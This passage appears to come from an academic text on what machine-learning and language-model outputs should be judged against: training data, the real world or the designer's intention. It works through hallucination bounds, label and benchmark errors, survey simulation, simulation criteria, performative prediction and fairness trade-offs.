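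The first sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data to the model. The rest, −Σ P(x) log P(x), is the entropy of the data, which measures how varied they are. The entropy depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. Any adjustment that lowers the cross-entropy therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount.

Suppose that 70 of 100 past borrowers with identical records repaid their loans, and a model gives all 100 the same probability of repaying. The figures below use natural logarithms.

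| Model's probability of repaying | Cross-entropy | Entropy of the data | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 |

The loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the share in the data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) makes the same point about language models, whose initial training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model and the distribution of its training text.

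The training engine compares the model only with the sample, never with the world or anyone's intention. If the distance to the sample is still large after training, the likely cause is a fault in the engine, unsuitable settings, or a type of model too simple for the task. The developer can investigate these without collecting new data.

### Memorised samples and held-out data

A system at distance zero from the sample can still perform badly on new data. For example, a lookup table might store the 100 training photographs with their labels and pick a label at random for any other photograph. Each training photograph has one label, and the table returns it with probability 1, so the cross-entropy is zero. A model that sorts faces by their features also labels all 100 correctly. With the sample as the reference, the two systems are equally good. On new faces from the population, the lookup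 table is wrong half the time and the other model is wrong 10% of the time.

Developers detect memorisation by holding back part of the data and testing the model on it after training. If they hold back 20 of the 100 faces, the lookup table will get about ten of them right, while the feature-based model will get all 20. The reference is then the distribution that the examples came from, rather than the sample itself. This is a considerable improvement, and someone who defends the training data as a reference should probably mean this distribution.

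But held-out examples share the source's faults. The 20 faces are all typical because the developers collected only typical faces, so the feature-based model scores 100% and the test doesn't reveal its errors about untypical people. Even if the developers had photographed people from the population at random, 20 held-out faces would have about a 12% chance of including no untypical one. Similarly, if most wolves in a collection of photographs stand in snow, so will most of the wolves held back for testing. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, warns that a system trained mostly on men and lighter-skinned people will misidentify darker-skinned women more often. A test set drawn from the same collection would contain few such women, so these errors would have little effect on the overall score.

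### When conditions change

Even a source that was once representative can stop resembling the conditions in which people use the system, for example because the mix of inputs changes. The face classifier is wrong about every untypical face, so its error rate equals the share of such faces, which is 10% in the original population but could be 40% in another group.

The relation between inputs and answers can change too. Suppose a recession lowers the repayment rate from 70% to 50% among applicants whose records look the same as before. A model that still predicts 0.7 is now off by 0.2. A monitor that compares incoming records with the training records would detect no difference, and the lender would learn of the problem only when people defaulted.

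In both examples, neither the model nor its training data has changed, so the distance between them stays the same. Judged against those data, the system performs as well as it did on the day of its release. The developer could retrain it on newer data, but to know that the old data are out of date, the developer needs evidence about current conditions, which the old data do not contain.

Language models have the same problem when users' questions differ from the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. This question may be rare in training text, and some models may get it wrong. Kalai and Vempala mention prompts that no answer could truthfully complete because their premise is false, such as a request to name the 15 elves of an invented place.

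### A lower limit on false statements

Better data would answer most of these objections. But Kalai and Vempala proved that even when everything in the training data is true and conditions never change, a language model calibrated to its source must make false statements at a certain rate. When plausible, such statements are called hallucinations. In May 2025, for example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it was known. It gave three different dates, none in autumn, when his birthday falls.

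To define calibration against the source, we group together all statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if the source produces statements from each group as often as the model does. A model can meet this condition while giving true and false statements the same probability.

The 2023 theorem makes four main assumptions about the statements it covers:

- Each document contains at most one of them.
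- The training documents contain only true ones.
- Plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all the statements that the data omit are equally likely to be true.

Kalai and Vempala call the last assumption the most important. It restricts the theorem to arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, and excludes facts that follow from a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger. Under these assumptions, with high probability,

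false-statement rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

The share of facts seen once is the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents. It appears in the formula because it estimates how much is missing from the data. If one document is removed at random, the remaining documents lack its fact exactly when that fact occurred only once. If this happens for 20% of documents, then about 20% of further documents from the same source should contain facts that the sample lacks. A calibrated model has to give new statements roughly that much probability, but almost all of them are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones.

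The 2025 paper reaches a more general result by turning the language model into a classifier. Let E be the set of plausible false statements and V the set of valid ones. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E. Half of its test consists of true statements from the source and half of falsehoods picked at random. Then

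false-statement rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between how often the source and the model produce statements above the cut-off.

The proof is short when there are no prompts. If the classifier accepts a share s of all falsehoods, the model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so it produces them at least a share s of the time. If the classifier rejects a share r of the source's true statements, the source produces statements at or below the cut-off a share r of the time, and the model must do so too, to within δ. At most |V| of these statements are true, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so true statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to this share. The rest must be false. Adding the two shares of false output gives the result, since s + r is twice the classifier's error rate.

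Cross-entropy training tends to make δ small. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the cut-off by a common factor, then rescaling the total to 1. They show that δ is the rate at which the loss starts to change as the factor moves away from 1. If δ is not zero, changing the factor slightly in one direction would reduce the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. The false statements are therefore a side effect of fitting the model to its training data.

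### Birthdays that appear once

Kalai and colleagues illustrate their result with birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a model that has had only its initial training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday appears many times, but an ordinary person's may appear only in an obituary.

Their theorem for arbitrary facts allows a more exact calculation. Suppose the corpus has 100 million statements of birthdays, 20 million of which concern people who appear only once. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates. The theorem's lower limit on the error rate is this 20% share, minus 2/364 (0.5 percentage points) for the small chance of guessing correctly and about 1.5 points for the randomness of the sample. A calibrated model is therefore wrong at least 18% of the time, with at least 99% probability. A matching result shows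 that some calibrated model is wrong at most 20.1% of the time, so the lower limit is close to the best possible.

The guarantee depends on the size of the corpus. With only 100,000 statements, the allowance for randomness is 33 percentage points, which is more than the 20% it is subtracted from. The theorem then guarantees nothing, although 20% may still be a reasonable estimate.

The result also does not explain some of the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for citing court cases that a language model had invented. They expect references to publications to appear several times in a large corpus, so they see no statistical need for a model to invent them. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. Other errors come from a model poorly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds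 are in "DEEPSEEK", but a later model from the same company, which writes out its reasoning, reliably counts one.

Both papers deny that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no false statements, but its output poorly matches the distribution of ordinary text. Developers also train language models further after the initial stage, which can reduce false statements but worsen calibration.

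Kalai and colleagues blame the false statements that remain partly on how developers score their models. Nine of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, guessing an unknown birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and guessing a birthday loses almost nine on average.

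### Tests and replies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on simple models of film records. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and the model generated each item based only on the one before it. It could therefore join the beginning of one true record to the end of another and produce a false one. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. This is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration also rose.

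Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating a small part of the training examples, in some cases only 5%. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. This is strong evidence against judging models only by how closely they match the training distribution, since a worse match made them more truthful.

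Hallucination also has causes other than missing facts. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions had given substantial probability to the right answer in 16% to 47% of their hallucinations, with a higher share in larger models. Collecting more facts might not help in these cases. The theorem is consistent with additional causes because it sets only a lower limit on false statements.

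Das and Srivastava question the theorem's definition of a fact, which is any statement that the source of the training data can produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. Kalai and Vempala say that defining facts separately would require more notation but wouldn't change their results. As written, though, the definition makes the training source the only standard of truth.

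Within this framework, Das and Srivastava prove that a model that assigns any probability to statements outside its training data almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. The model cannot distinguish unseen facts from unseen falsehoods, so if it spreads its probability over many new statements, most of them will be false, and if it concentrates on a few, it will probably pick the wrong ones. More data alone does not remove the problem. They suggest that feedback on whether outputs are true might reduce hallucination even if the model still produces new statements.

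In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object that under the original assumptions a model could say almost nothing both new and true. In science, known results make some untested claims much more plausible than others. They therefore drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and add a "frontier" of claims that the data support but don't settle. A model that draws on the frontier should produce one falsehood per discovery if each claim there has a 50% chance of being true, and four if the chance is 20%.

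They tested this in materials science and genomics by training models on datasets with different shares of facts that appear only once. The models then had to find chemical formulas or DNA changes that were newer than anything they had been trained on. Models trained on a larger share of such facts made more correct discoveries. If the training sample is the reference, a discovery and a plausible falsehood are the same kind of departure from it, because the sample contains neither.

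### Is a false birthday a miscomputation?

A model that is calibrated to its training source but states a false birthday has not fully matched its reference, because calibration is weaker than a full match. The source in the theorem contains only true statements, so a model with exactly the same distribution would never state a false one. Kalai and colleagues make this point, and add that learning such a model would require a prohibitive amount of data.

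A simplified version of the birthday example shows how far a calibrated model can be from the source. Suppose 80% of questions are about people in the training data, and every system answers these correctly. The other 20% are about people who are not in the training data. The source always gives the right date, never "I don't know". The distances below compare the joint distributions of questions and answers, using natural logarithms.

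| Response about people the data omit | False statements | Total variation from the source | Divergence from source to system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses a date | 20% | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| Guesses one time in ten, otherwise says "I don't know" | 2% | 0.20 | 1.64 |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0% | 0.20 | infinite |

Total variation is almost the same for all three systems. All three would fail at a threshold of 0.05, and no system trained on these data could be expected to pass, because the data don't indicate the missing dates. The system that always guesses is closest to the source in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which training minimises, and the system that makes no false statements is furthest away, because a guess gives the true date a probability of 1/365, while "I don't know" gives it zero.

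Whether the false birthday is a miscomputation therefore depends on in what way the system must match its source. If it only has to be calibrated to the source, it has done what it should. If it has to reproduce the source's distribution, both false dates and answers of "I don't know" are departures.

The false date also differs from the lender's unavoidable errors about individual applicants, because a language model can decline to give a date, while a lender must approve or refuse each application. We can reasonably call the false date a miscomputation if the system should have declined. But that requirement has to come from the people who design or use the system, because the training data do not contain it. Obituaries and biographies state birthdays and hardly ever say that a date is unknown.

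## What if the real world is the reference?

The main reason to judge a system by the real world is that its users want to know the facts, and the consequences of its predictions depend on them. Someone who asks a language model for a person's birthday wants to know when that person was born, and a patient who has a scan wants to know whether there is a tumour. Neither cares how well the answer fits the model's training data. Similarly, a lender loses money when a borrower defaults, whatever its old records contain.

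If the real world is the reference, we can also explain what is wrong with bad training data. The developers' photographs of typical faces are a poor sample only because the population includes other faces, and the lender's records became misleading only because a recession changed how many people repay. Buda and colleagues also use this reference to define a prediction error.

But a developer can't compare outputs with the world directly. Someone has to collect cases and find out the right answer for each, and both steps can go wrong. A lender, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it approves 60 of 100 applicants and 54 of them repay. If it had approved all 100, the number who repaid could have been anywhere from 54, if none of the other 40 did, to 94, if all of them did. Keeping better records on the 60 borrowers would not narrow this range. Lending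 to a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse would narrow it, but some of them would default.

### Wrong labels

Even when the sample is good, some of its labels may be false. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) looked for false labels in the test sets of ten popular datasets. It used confident learning, which roughly means training a model and flagging the examples where the model assigns a high probability to a different label. People then checked the flagged examples. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The true figure is probably higher, because this method can miss wrong labels, especially if the model has learned to reproduce the labelers' mistakes.

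A label error rate of 3.3% is large compared with the error rate of a good model. A model that always gave the true answer would disagree with 3.3% of the labels. A model that disagrees with only 2% of them must have repeated some of the wrong ones, and its real error rate could be anywhere from 1.3% to 5.3%. Its better score therefore doesn't prove that it is the better model.

Wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 33 of 1,000 test images have the wrong label. Model A misclassifies 10 of the correctly labelled images and gets the rest right, so it makes 10 errors but disagrees with 43 labels. Model B misclassifies 15 of the correctly labelled images and repeats 20 of the wrong labels, so it makes 35 errors but disagrees with only 28 labels. This could happen if the same people labelled the training data and model B learned to repeat their mistakes. However, the study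 found that removing or correcting the wrong labels did not change the ranking of models on these benchmarks. The labels therefore seem better suited to comparing models than to measuring how often any of them is wrong.

An average can also hide errors concentrated in a rare category. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are seriously ill, and doctors label all 10,000 using a test that is right for 99% of the ill patients and 99% of the others. The test labels 99 of the ill patients "seriously ill", but also 99 of the other 9,900. The labels are 99% accurate overall, yet half of the "seriously ill" labels are false. A screening system that correctly cleared those 99 healthier patients would appear to have missed half the serious cases.

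### Correct answers marked wrong

Benchmarks for advanced AI systems have the same problem, and their owners and users found many cases of it in 2026. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of the hardest part, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. When the stored answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves the problem loses the point. Some errors may not have this effect, so the share of correct solutions marked wrong may have been lower than 42%.

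SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks taken from real software, counts a task as solved if the model's code passes a set of tests, rather than comparing the code with a stored answer. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. For instance, a test may call a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

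The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the tasks where it was most likely to find such faults. The faulty tasks it found make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. The choice of tasks also made overly lenient tests hard to find, because such tests accept bad code and so mostly affect tasks that models pass.

With these tests, a model that solved all 500 tasks correctly could score as low as 84%. A higher score may mean the model happened to write its code the way the tests required, or remembered the original solution. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

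### When annotators disagree

Checking labels more carefully helps only if there is one right answer. Annotators, the people who attach labels, might have to decide whether "the man is a musician" follows from "a man is holding a guitar on a stage". One annotator says yes, because that is what most readers would assume. Another says the sentence doesn't settle it, because he could be carrying the guitar for someone else. Both have read the sentence carefully, but they disagree about how strictly to interpret "follows".

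If 60 of 100 annotators answer "follows" and 40 answer "open", a developer could use the majority's answer as the label, a randomly chosen annotator's answer, or the 60–40 split itself. Which system scores best depends on this choice.

| System | Differs from the majority | Differs from a random annotator | Total variation from the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "follows" | 0% | 40% | 0.40 |
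| Answers "follows" 60% of the time, at random | 40% | 48% | 0 |

The numbers resemble those of the two lenders, one of whom approved everyone while the other guessed. Each applicant would either repay or default, so the guessing lender was wrong more often. But for the guitar sentence, there may be no fact beyond the annotators' judgments that makes 40 of them wrong. A system reporting that about 60% of readers would accept the inference gives more useful information than either system in the table.

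Some disagreement comes only from carelessness, but we can't identify it from the counts alone. If 10 annotators in 100 give a different answer from the rest, they may have clicked the wrong button or they may share an unusual reading. Asking them again would help to separate the two, since probably only those who clicked the wrong button would change their answers.

Agreement among annotators doesn't prove that a label is true either. Ten annotators could all label a man with feminine features "female". That label accurately records how he looks to other people, but it is an error if the developer wanted to know his gender.

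### Labels that stand in for something else

Developers often use an available label in place of what they want to know. Such a label is a proxy. Prison services want to know who will commit another crime, but nobody has a full record of crimes. The Catalan data therefore record returns to prison, and the COMPAS data record rearrests.

A proxy does most harm when it is more accurate for some groups than for others. For example, suppose two districts each have 1,000 people recently released from prison, 300 of whom commit another crime. The police patrol the first district more heavily, so they arrest 200 of the 300 there but only 100 of the 300 in the second. A model that predicts a risk of 20% in the first district and 10% in the second is perfectly calibrated against the arrest records. But the actual risk is 30% in both, so the model underestimates both and makes the first district look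 twice as dangerous as the second. More arrest records would only repeat the false difference. The developer would need another source, such as a survey of victims, to discover it.

Sometimes the label is calculated from the model's own inputs. In teaching slides from Heidelberg University, Riezler and Hagmann call this circularity. For example, doctors commonly define obesity in adults as a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 30 or more. A model that receives height and weight can predict this label almost perfectly by rediscovering the formula, without learning anything else about the patients. As Riezler and Hagmann point out, such a model fails on new data that lack the defining measurements. A developer who saw only the accuracy might mistake it for an excellent model of the world.

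### Simulating survey answers

In the real world, each case usually has one outcome. An applicant repays or defaults, and a probability of 0.7 describes a group of applicants that someone has chosen to treat as similar. In opinion surveys, however, researchers want to know the spread of answers itself. Some researchers hope that language models can replace or supplement surveys by predicting how a population would answer, and for this use the reference is a distribution.

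Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of people's answers to multiple-choice questions, ranging from political surveys to economic games and moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a train will kill five people unless the participant diverts it to a track where it will kill two. The model reads a description of a group, such as workers on an American website for paid tasks, and predicts what share of the group chose each option. The score compares its prediction with a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

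S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q)/TV(P, U))

Here P is the distribution of human answers, Q is the model's prediction, U is the uniform distribution, and TV is total variation distance. If 80% of people would divert the train and the model predicts 65%, its distance from the human answers is 0.15. The uniform guess has a distance of 0.30, so the model scores 50. An exact prediction scores 100, and a model further from the human answers than the uniform guess gets a negative score.

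The formula divides by zero when people split evenly, so Hu and colleagues replace TV(P, U) with its average over all the questions in the dataset. The uniform guess still averages 0 on each dataset, although it scores 100 on any question where people split evenly.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.80. Most of the others scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Models released since then may do better, as scores generally rose with model size. Letting a model reason at length before answering made almost no difference. It raised one model's score from 27.77 to 28.99 and lowered Claude's to 39.46.

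Hu and colleagues conclude that even the best model's predictions are closer to a uniform distribution than to the human answers, but this does not follow from the score. If 80% of people choose one of two options and a model predicts 98%, the prediction is 0.18 from the human answers, which gives a score of 40, and 0.48 from the uniform distribution. The score measures how far a model is from the human answers but not in which direction, so a model that exaggerates a consensus can get the same score as one that understates it.

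The direction matters because training seems to push models towards exaggeration. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models, which have had only their initial training, with versions trained further to follow instructions. The further training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank as people's answers varied more, and the base models did better on the questions that divided people most.

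Later training may make a chatbot more helpful to one user but less suitable for representing a divided public. One explanation is that initial and later training often minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence in different directions. Initial training minimises the divergence from the data to the model, which penalises the model for leaving out answers that appear in the data. Later training often minimises a divergence from the model to a target, which the model can keep low by concentrating on one good answer and ignoring other acceptable ones.

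Some of the difference between the base and instruction-trained models may, however, come from how they were asked. Hu and colleagues read the probability of each answer option directly from the base models, but asked the instruction-trained models to state percentages in words, because this gave much better results for those models. The two methods also measure different things, since a model could correctly state that 60% of people favour a policy and still say it favours the policy every time someone asks for its own answer.

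Models did best on ordinary survey questions about opinions and worse on choices between risky options. Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on conspiracy beliefs, manipulative attitudes and joke ratings. Five models were also tested on predicting the answers of specific groups, and they scored 1.27 to 4.61 points lower on average than they did for the general population. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice, at 9.91 points, and smallest for men and women, at 1.24. Hu and colleagues chose the questions on which groups differed most, so the drop would probably be smaller on typical questions.

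Even when the real world is the reference, the developer measures it through a sample. Only 8 of the 20 datasets used representative sampling. Even a perfect model of the population would not exactly match the answers of a limited number of participants. If a population is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, a survey of 100 people will miss the true share by about 4 percentage points on average. With an average uniform distance of 0.30, this sampling error would lower a perfect model's score by about 13 points. With 1,000 people, the loss would be about 4 points. Hu and colleagues limited this loss by choosing datasets with many participants. They did not test combinations such as women aged 30 to 49 because the groups would have been too small.

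### Three criteria of validity

SimBench gives a score but no rule for when a simulation is good enough. Manganini, drawing on work with Primiero, proposes criteria that could serve as such a rule for learned models in general. Under these criteria, the model counts as a simulation of a target system, the part of the world the model is about.

The criteria adapt three relations from the study of conventional computer simulations, where a program's behaviour is fixed. In a bisimulation, the program displays all the target's behaviours and no others. In a simulation, it displays only behaviours of the target but may leave some out. In an approximate simulation, it displays some of the target's behaviours and also some that the target lacks. Learned models need different versions because they assign probabilities to outcomes and because nobody can fully observe how they work. Manganini therefore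 defines three "weak" relations:

- Weak bisimulation: every outcome the model gives has the same probability in the model as in the target.
- Weak simulation: every outcome the model gives has at least the probability it has in the target.
- Weak approximate simulation: some of the outcomes the model gives have the same probability as in the target, but others do not.

Manganini calls the first criterion the strictest and the last the most relaxed, and leaves a full formal treatment for later work. A small example shows what the current definitions imply. The target is the weather in a town where 50% of winter days are dry, 30% are rainy and 20% are snowy.

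| Model's probabilities (dry, rain, snow) | Total variation | Weak bisimulation | Weak simulation | Weak approximate simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.49, 0.31, 0.20 | 0.01 | no | no | yes |
| 0.48, 0.31, 0.21 | 0.02 | no | no | no |
| 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.20 | no | yes | no |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.80 | no | yes | no |

A model that gives all three outcomes can satisfy weak simulation only by matching the target exactly. Its probabilities and the target's both add up to 1, so the differences between them add up to 0. If no difference is negative, all of them must be 0. A model can therefore satisfy weak simulation without an exact match only if it omits an outcome and gives the omitted probability to the others. The model in the last row, which predicts snow every day, satisfies weak simulation this way, while the almost perfect model in the second row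 does not satisfy it. If the condition also applied to outcomes that the model never gives, only an exact match would pass.

The order from strict to relaxed doesn't hold either. The fourth model satisfies weak simulation but not weak approximate simulation, because none of its probabilities matches the target. The third model is within 0.02 of the target but satisfies none of the criteria. Both problems arise partly because the definitions require probabilities to match exactly, which a trained model will hardly ever achieve. If probabilities counted as matching when they differed by at most 0.02, the second and third models would satisfy weak bisimulation. But someone would have to justify the 0.02, as with any other threshold.

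Ceragioli and Primiero use a similar condition more successfully when they compare a copy of a model with the original. The copy must give at least the original's probability, but only for chosen outcomes. Their example is software that grades hepatitis from absent to extreme. A copy that slightly overestimates the probabilities of the moderate, major and extreme grades may be acceptable if doctors use it to decide who needs further tests. They also note that the condition requires an exact match if it covers every outcome.

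In the town, a road service might require only that the model never understate snow. A forecast of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 would then pass, which seems right for a service that would rather send out its lorries too often than too rarely. But a forecast of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 would pass too, so the service would also need an upper limit, such as a total variation of at most 0.10.

Manganini connects weak simulation with underfitting and weak approximate simulation with overfitting. In the usual sense, a model underfits when it is too simple to capture the pattern in its training data, and overfits when it captures chance patterns in that data that don't recur in new cases. Both terms depend on how the model relates to training data and new data, but the three criteria compare only the model and the target, so they aren't enough to tell whether a model underfits or overfits.

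The weather model in the fourth row could easily be overfitted. It might have been trained on ten days, six dry and four rainy, and have reproduced those shares exactly. Ten days without snow are not very unusual in this town, with a probability of about 11%. Yet the model satisfies weak simulation, which Manganini associates with underfitting. A crude model, on the other hand, might give dry, rain, snow, hail and fog a probability of 0.20 each, in a town that never has hail or fog. It satisfies weak approximate simulation, because its probability for snow is right and the others are wrong. But it has learned no pattern, so "overfitting" is the wrong word for it. The lookup table that memorised its training photographs is an extreme case of overfitting, yet it only answers "male" or "female". It would be clearer to describe the two faults as omitting real outcomes and adding unreal ones.

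### Predictions that change their target

Many predictions affect the people they are about. Computer scientists call these predictions performative. For example, a hospital might use a model to warn doctors about patients who are likely to get worse. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 80 of whom would get worse without treatment, and the doctors' treatment saves 60 of them. Only 20 of the 100 get worse, so judged by the records, the model appears to have been wrong about 80 patients, when it was wrong about only 20. If the developers retrained it on these records, it could learn that such patients are in little danger and stop flagging them.

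The right reference here is what would have happened without the warning, which nobody observes for a patient who was treated. The hospital could estimate it by withholding some warnings at random, but this would put patients at risk. It could more safely use records from before the system was introduced, though these may be out of date.

Other predictions help to make themselves true. Suppose a lender charges more interest when it predicts a higher risk, and higher interest makes it harder to repay. If the lender predicts that a share d of borrowers will default, the share that does default is

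0.10 + 0.5d

A lender that predicts a 10% default rate will see 15% of borrowers default. If it corrects the prediction to 15%, the default rate rises to 17.5%, and further corrections bring both numbers closer to 20%. At 20%, comparing the prediction with the world would reveal no error. But fewer people would have defaulted if the lender had kept its inaccurate prediction of 10%.

Some predictions make themselves false. If a navigation app announces that a road will be congested and all drivers avoid it, the road will be clear. If the app announces that the road will be clear, they will all take it and it will be congested. Neither output can match the world. The app could instead predict the share of drivers who will take the road. If a predicted share s leads a share 1 − s to take it, a prediction of one half is correct. But developers who always replaced the prediction with the latest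 observation would not necessarily find it. Starting from a prediction of 20%, they would observe 80%, predict 80%, observe 20%, and so on indefinitely.

There can also be more than one correct prediction. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, its customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If the forecaster announces that the bank is safe, they may leave their money there, and the bank survives. Either forecast would come true, so a forecaster who aims only to be accurate has no reason to prefer one to the other.

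## What if the designer's intention is the reference?

One reason to judge a system by its designer's intention is that accuracy sometimes gives no reason to prefer one output over another. If a trusted forecaster can save a bank by predicting that it will survive, or ruin it by predicting that it will fail, either forecast will be accurate. The people who commissioned the forecast presumably want the bank to survive, and this purpose settles which forecast to give.

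A more general reason comes from the philosophy of artefacts. According to intentionalism, an artefact's function is what its designer intended it to do. A smoke alarm is for detecting smoke even if it is new and has never detected any, or has a faulty sensor and can't. Intentionalism also explains why the plus-sign program is wrong, since whoever wanted the program wanted it to compute factorials.

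Manganini distinguishes a strong version of intentionalism, on which the designer's intention alone is enough to give an artifact its function, from more cautious ones. On the strong version, a perpetual-motion machine has the function of producing free energy. Cautious intentionalists rule out such "phantom functions" by adding conditions, for instance that at least some copies can do the job.

The main rival is the evolutionary view, on which an artefact's function is the effect that has led people to keep reproducing it. In an example Manganini discusses, one could argue that high-heeled shoes function to restrict their wearers, whatever their designers intended, if that effect explains why people still make them. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin discusses the related idea that learned systems get their functions from their histories of learning or selection.

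The wolf classifier is a difficult case for this rival. Training kept the settings that gave the right labels on the sample, and these settings respond to snow. If training selected them for responding to snow, the classifier does its job when it labels a dog in snow "wolf". A defender could reply that training selected them for recognising wolves, with snow only as the means. Nearly every wolf in the photographs stands in snow, so the photographs hardly distinguish the two descriptions, but the designer's intention does.

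A designer may also want outputs that don't match the world as it is. Suppose men hold 90% of a company's engineering jobs, partly because managers overlooked qualified women. A model that recommends men 90% of the time matches both the company's records and its actual workforce, but it would not satisfy a designer who built it to find good engineers. For such cases, Buda and colleagues propose an ideal distribution, which is the distribution of outputs the designer would want. They use the term "implementation miscomputation" for cases where part of the system carries out the designer's intentions badly. An ideal, unbiased distribution represents those intentions when the concern is fairness, and the ground truth represents them when the concern is accuracy.

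Their tests of Microsoft's Bing Image Creator mix the two references. For the prompts "A person holding a spoon" and "A person holding a fork", they approve of the pictures because gender and race are fairly distributed, and because left-handed people appear about as often as in the real world. They thus judge gender against a balance that somebody wants and handedness against a fact about the population. For a person holding a knife in a kitchen, they suggest an implementation miscomputation because the numbers of men and women are unequal. However, they display only four images for this prompt, and a generator that produced men and women equally often would give an uneven split in five out of eight sets of four. A firm verdict would need many more images.

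### Fairness, accuracy and the ideal distribution

Developers usually expect a fairer system to be less accurate. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) argue in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that whether it is depends on the distribution used to measure accuracy. Their standard of fairness is equal opportunity, which requires that qualified people in every group have the same chance of being wrongly rejected.

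In their example, an institution accepts or rejects people by exam score. Half of each group is qualified, and the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Qualified people average 4 in both groups. Unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the unprivileged group, so the exam separates qualified from unqualified people less well there.

The cut-off with the fewest errors lies halfway between the two averages, at 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the unprivileged group. (The paper gives 1.5 for the latter, which must be a slip.) With these cut-offs, the institution wrongly rejects 2.3% of qualified people in the privileged group and 6.7% in the unprivileged group, so it violates equal opportunity.

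It could lower the unprivileged group's cut-off to 2. That would reduce the group's wrongful rejections to 2.3%, but raise its wrongful acceptances from 6.7% to 15.9% and its overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%. Or it could raise the privileged group's cut-off to 2.5, which would increase that group's error rate from 2.3% to 3.7% without benefiting anyone in the other group.

Dutta and colleagues generalise this with Chernoff information, a measure of how well the data separate two kinds of people. If P₀ is the distribution of scores among unqualified people and P₁ the distribution among qualified people, it is

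C(P₀, P₁) = −min log Σ P₀(x)¹⁻ᵘ P₁(x)ᵘ

where the minimum is over all u between 0 and 1. If the two distributions are identical, the sum is 1 and C is zero. The less they overlap, the larger C becomes. With the best cut-off, the rates of wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance are each at most e⁻ᶜ. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages d apart, C equals d²/8, which gives 2 for the privileged group and 9/8 for the other.

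Their first theorem is that if C is the same for both groups, the most accurate rule for each group satisfies equal opportunity. If C differs, the most accurate rules violate equal opportunity, and any rules that satisfy it are less accurate for at least one group. The trade-off arises because the data are less informative about one group.

Here, "accurate" and "fair" refer to bounds like e⁻ᶜ, not actual error rates, and the bounds can be loose. In the exam example, the bounds are 14% and 32%, while the true rates are 2.3% and 6.7%. The bounds can also rank groups wrongly. A test that reveals the answer for 70% of people and nothing about the rest has an error rate of 15% and a C of 1.20. A test that is wrong for a random 10% of people has a lower error rate, but its C is only 0.51, so its bound is higher. For bell curves of equal width, as in the exam example, the bounds and the true error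 rates rank groups in the same order.

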